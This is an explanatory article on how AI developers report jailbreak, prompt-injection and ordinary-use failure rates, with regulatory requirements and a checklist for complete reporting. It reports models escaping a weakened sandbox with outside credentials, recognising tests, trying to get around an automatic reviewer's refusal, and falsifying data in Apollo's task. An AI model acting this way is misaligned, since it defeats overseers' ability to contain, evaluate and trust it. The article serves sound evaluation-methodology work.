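Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises the adversarial results mostly in words. The model's cyber safeguards are "comparably robust" to those of Claude Fable 5.1, and it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reports. The company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A customer can learn from these descriptions whether a model has improved on the last one, but not how many attacks succeed. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it also refused malicious requests least often.

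Anthropic relies mainly on an automated audit to measure behaviour without an attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the audit as a test across thousands of simulated scenarios and reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. The scenarios include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. They weren't chosen to match the mix of work customers send, so even a perfect score wouldn't be an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

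Anthropic released two newer models in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that an agent isn't supposed to leave. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

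| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two models differ by about four scenarios, which could easily be chance, but the fall from 39% is far too large to be chance. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests.

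One of Anthropic's figures does come from real products. In early testing on Claude.ai and two other services, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, Help Net Security reports. This figure measures the burden on users, not how often the model does harm, and it comes without a baseline block rate. If the old filters blocked one request in 1,000, the new ones would block 450,000 out of a billion requests instead of a million. If the old filters blocked one in 100,000, the new ones would block 4,500 instead of 10,000. Anthropic also claims that the new filters are as robust as the old ones, but checking this would require an attack success rate for each version.

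Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports some internal safety test results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. A one-point improvement could mean that the failure rate fell from 1.5% to 0.5%, a reduction of two thirds, or from 30% to 29%, a reduction of one thirtieth. Google states that these results come from automated tests, not human evaluation or red-teaming, so they are not attack success rates.

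Readers may also have to consult several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August, mentions continuing work on jailbreak resistance and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations. The company summarizes its evaluation results in the cards and puts the full results in separate safety reports. Its index, *Model cards*, lists a newer card for its flagship Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October 2026.

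### Figures that look alike

OpenAI also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks by the company's own automated attacker. That figure is an average over single queries, so it can be consistent with Gray Swan's 8.5%. A failure rate of 0.21% per query would grow to about 3.1% over 15 independent attempts, and a different set of attacks could account for the remaining difference.

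The conversion is less reliable in the other direction, from many attempts to one. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Gray Swan's 8.5% after 15 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.6% for one attempt. If 8.5% of the scenarios failed every time and the others never did, the rate for one attempt would also be 8.5%. OpenAI's chart includes the results after one and ten attempts, so readers don't have to estimate the single-attempt rate.

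Two figures may not be comparable even if the tester and the number of attempts are the same. The Decoder reported a figure of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, also in a Gray Swan test. That would make Astra about four times as easy to hijack, but only if both companies used the same attacks, similar tasks and equivalent safeguards.

Readers can also mistake scores on difficult prompts for failure rates in ordinary use. On OpenAI's prompts about severe biological risks, the bare Astra model responded safely 99.8% of the time, which is 200 failures per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in only 15.9 of every 100,000 real ChatGPT responses. The difference doesn't make Astra 13 times as dangerous, because few ordinary queries resemble the prompts in the biology set.

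Safeguards can change the gap between models as well as their failure rates. OpenAI tested its agents in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval, which users get by default.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
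|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 1.7 |

A researcher who wants to know whether training has improved the model should compare the rows without the policy. A company deciding whether to upgrade should compare the rows with the policy, where Astra's advantage is much smaller. Neither pair of rows gives a failure rate for normal office work, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures.

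For Anthropic's newest models, it can be unclear which model a figure describes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology. A test of the underlying model without safeguards is therefore weak evidence of what Fable users will receive in these two fields, where misuse would do the most harm.

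A test can also change without being renamed. The main part of the Astra card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs. An appendix that OpenAI added 19 days after publication gives 7.3% for the same model, because the company had slightly updated the test. Anyone who compared the old figure with a new model's score on the updated test would misjudge the progress.

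### From a percentage to a count

A rate from a representative sample is easy to convert into an expected number of failures. If OpenAI's employees gave Astra a million coding tasks like the replayed ones, the rate of 34 flags per 54,218 tasks means that about 630 tasks would receive a serious flag. The 95% interval is about 430 to 880.

The same calculation doesn't work for a million customer tasks, because customers' work differs from that of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra and can pause a conversation after detecting a serious problem. The 630 would be flags, and an unknown share of them would be false alarms.

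Multiplying the 8.5% by a million would be a worse mistake, because it would treat every task as an attack with 15 attempts. The calculation should start with the number of attackers, which nobody has published. If 1,000 people each chose one of Gray Swan's scenarios at random and made 15 attempts with attacks like those in the test, about 85 would succeed. Real attackers would choose the scenarios that work best, so 85 could be far too low.

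Readers can't convert a relative figure such as "55% fewer blocks", or a change in percentage points, into an absolute rate unless the developer also publishes the original rate.

### What outside evaluators publish

Outside testers provide some of the clearest counts, though developers often publish them in their own system cards. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the sample sizes differ greatly. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its falsification rate in this version of the task is about one in 6,700. However, these figures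 come from one invented task, and Apollo had only three days for all of its tests.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is not directly comparable with the 99.8% that OpenAI measured without the filters, because the two organisations used different requests and scored the answers differently. SecureBio counted refusals, including answers with no real substance, while OpenAI counted any response that its policies allow. SecureBio also points out that answers that aren't refusals can vary a lot in risk.

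In SecureBio's test, Astra also refused more harmless biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, 4.7% compared with 1%. OpenAI's own biology test found a smaller increase, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's claim that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests may be true on average, but it did not hold for biology in either test.

Results from outside red-teamers are harder to interpret. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies without making the model much less capable. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, though it does say that part of its own automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. It added defences in response, but didn't publish how many jailbreaks it found or how much effort each one took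 to find.

Outside testers may not get the same version of a model as customers. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR received an early version of Anthropic's model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a reasonable way to find the upper limit of what a model could do, but a failure rate from one version may not hold for the next. He also complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score on its biology tests would trigger stricter rules. Without a threshold set in advance, readers can't tell whether a higher score should have changed the decision.

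### What the law requires

European and American rules require developers to test for severe risks and report serious incidents, but they don't prescribe a standard attack success rate or a failure rate for ordinary use.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to making their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, and to monitoring their models after release. They also commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as help with weapons of mass destruction. These estimates can be qualitative, so a developer may write "unlikely"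 instead of giving a number.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but are far too few to check a failure rate. Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The most common failures in ordinary use, such as fabricated facts, fall well below that level. Developers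 must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Incident reports of this kind can reveal failures that no test found, but they don't give a failure rate unless developers also report the number of conversations or agent runs.

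### What a complete report would include

For an attack success rate, a developer would need to state:

- the harmful goals, where the attacks came from and whether the attackers could adapt them to this model
- the success rate after one attempt and after larger stated numbers of attempts, with the time and money spent
- the results for the bare model and for the product with its safeguards on
- what counted as a success and who or what judged it
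- the number of goals and attacks, with a margin of error
- the share of harmless requests that the same version refused

For a failure rate in ordinary use, it would need to state:

- which users, products and dates the inputs came from, and which it left out
- the number of responses or agent runs, and the count and margin of error for each kind and severity of failure
- the share of flags that people confirmed, and an estimate of how many failures the grader missed
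- the exact version of the model, its system prompt and its safeguards
- how often the model showed signs of recognising a test
- the rate in real traffic after release, next to the forecast
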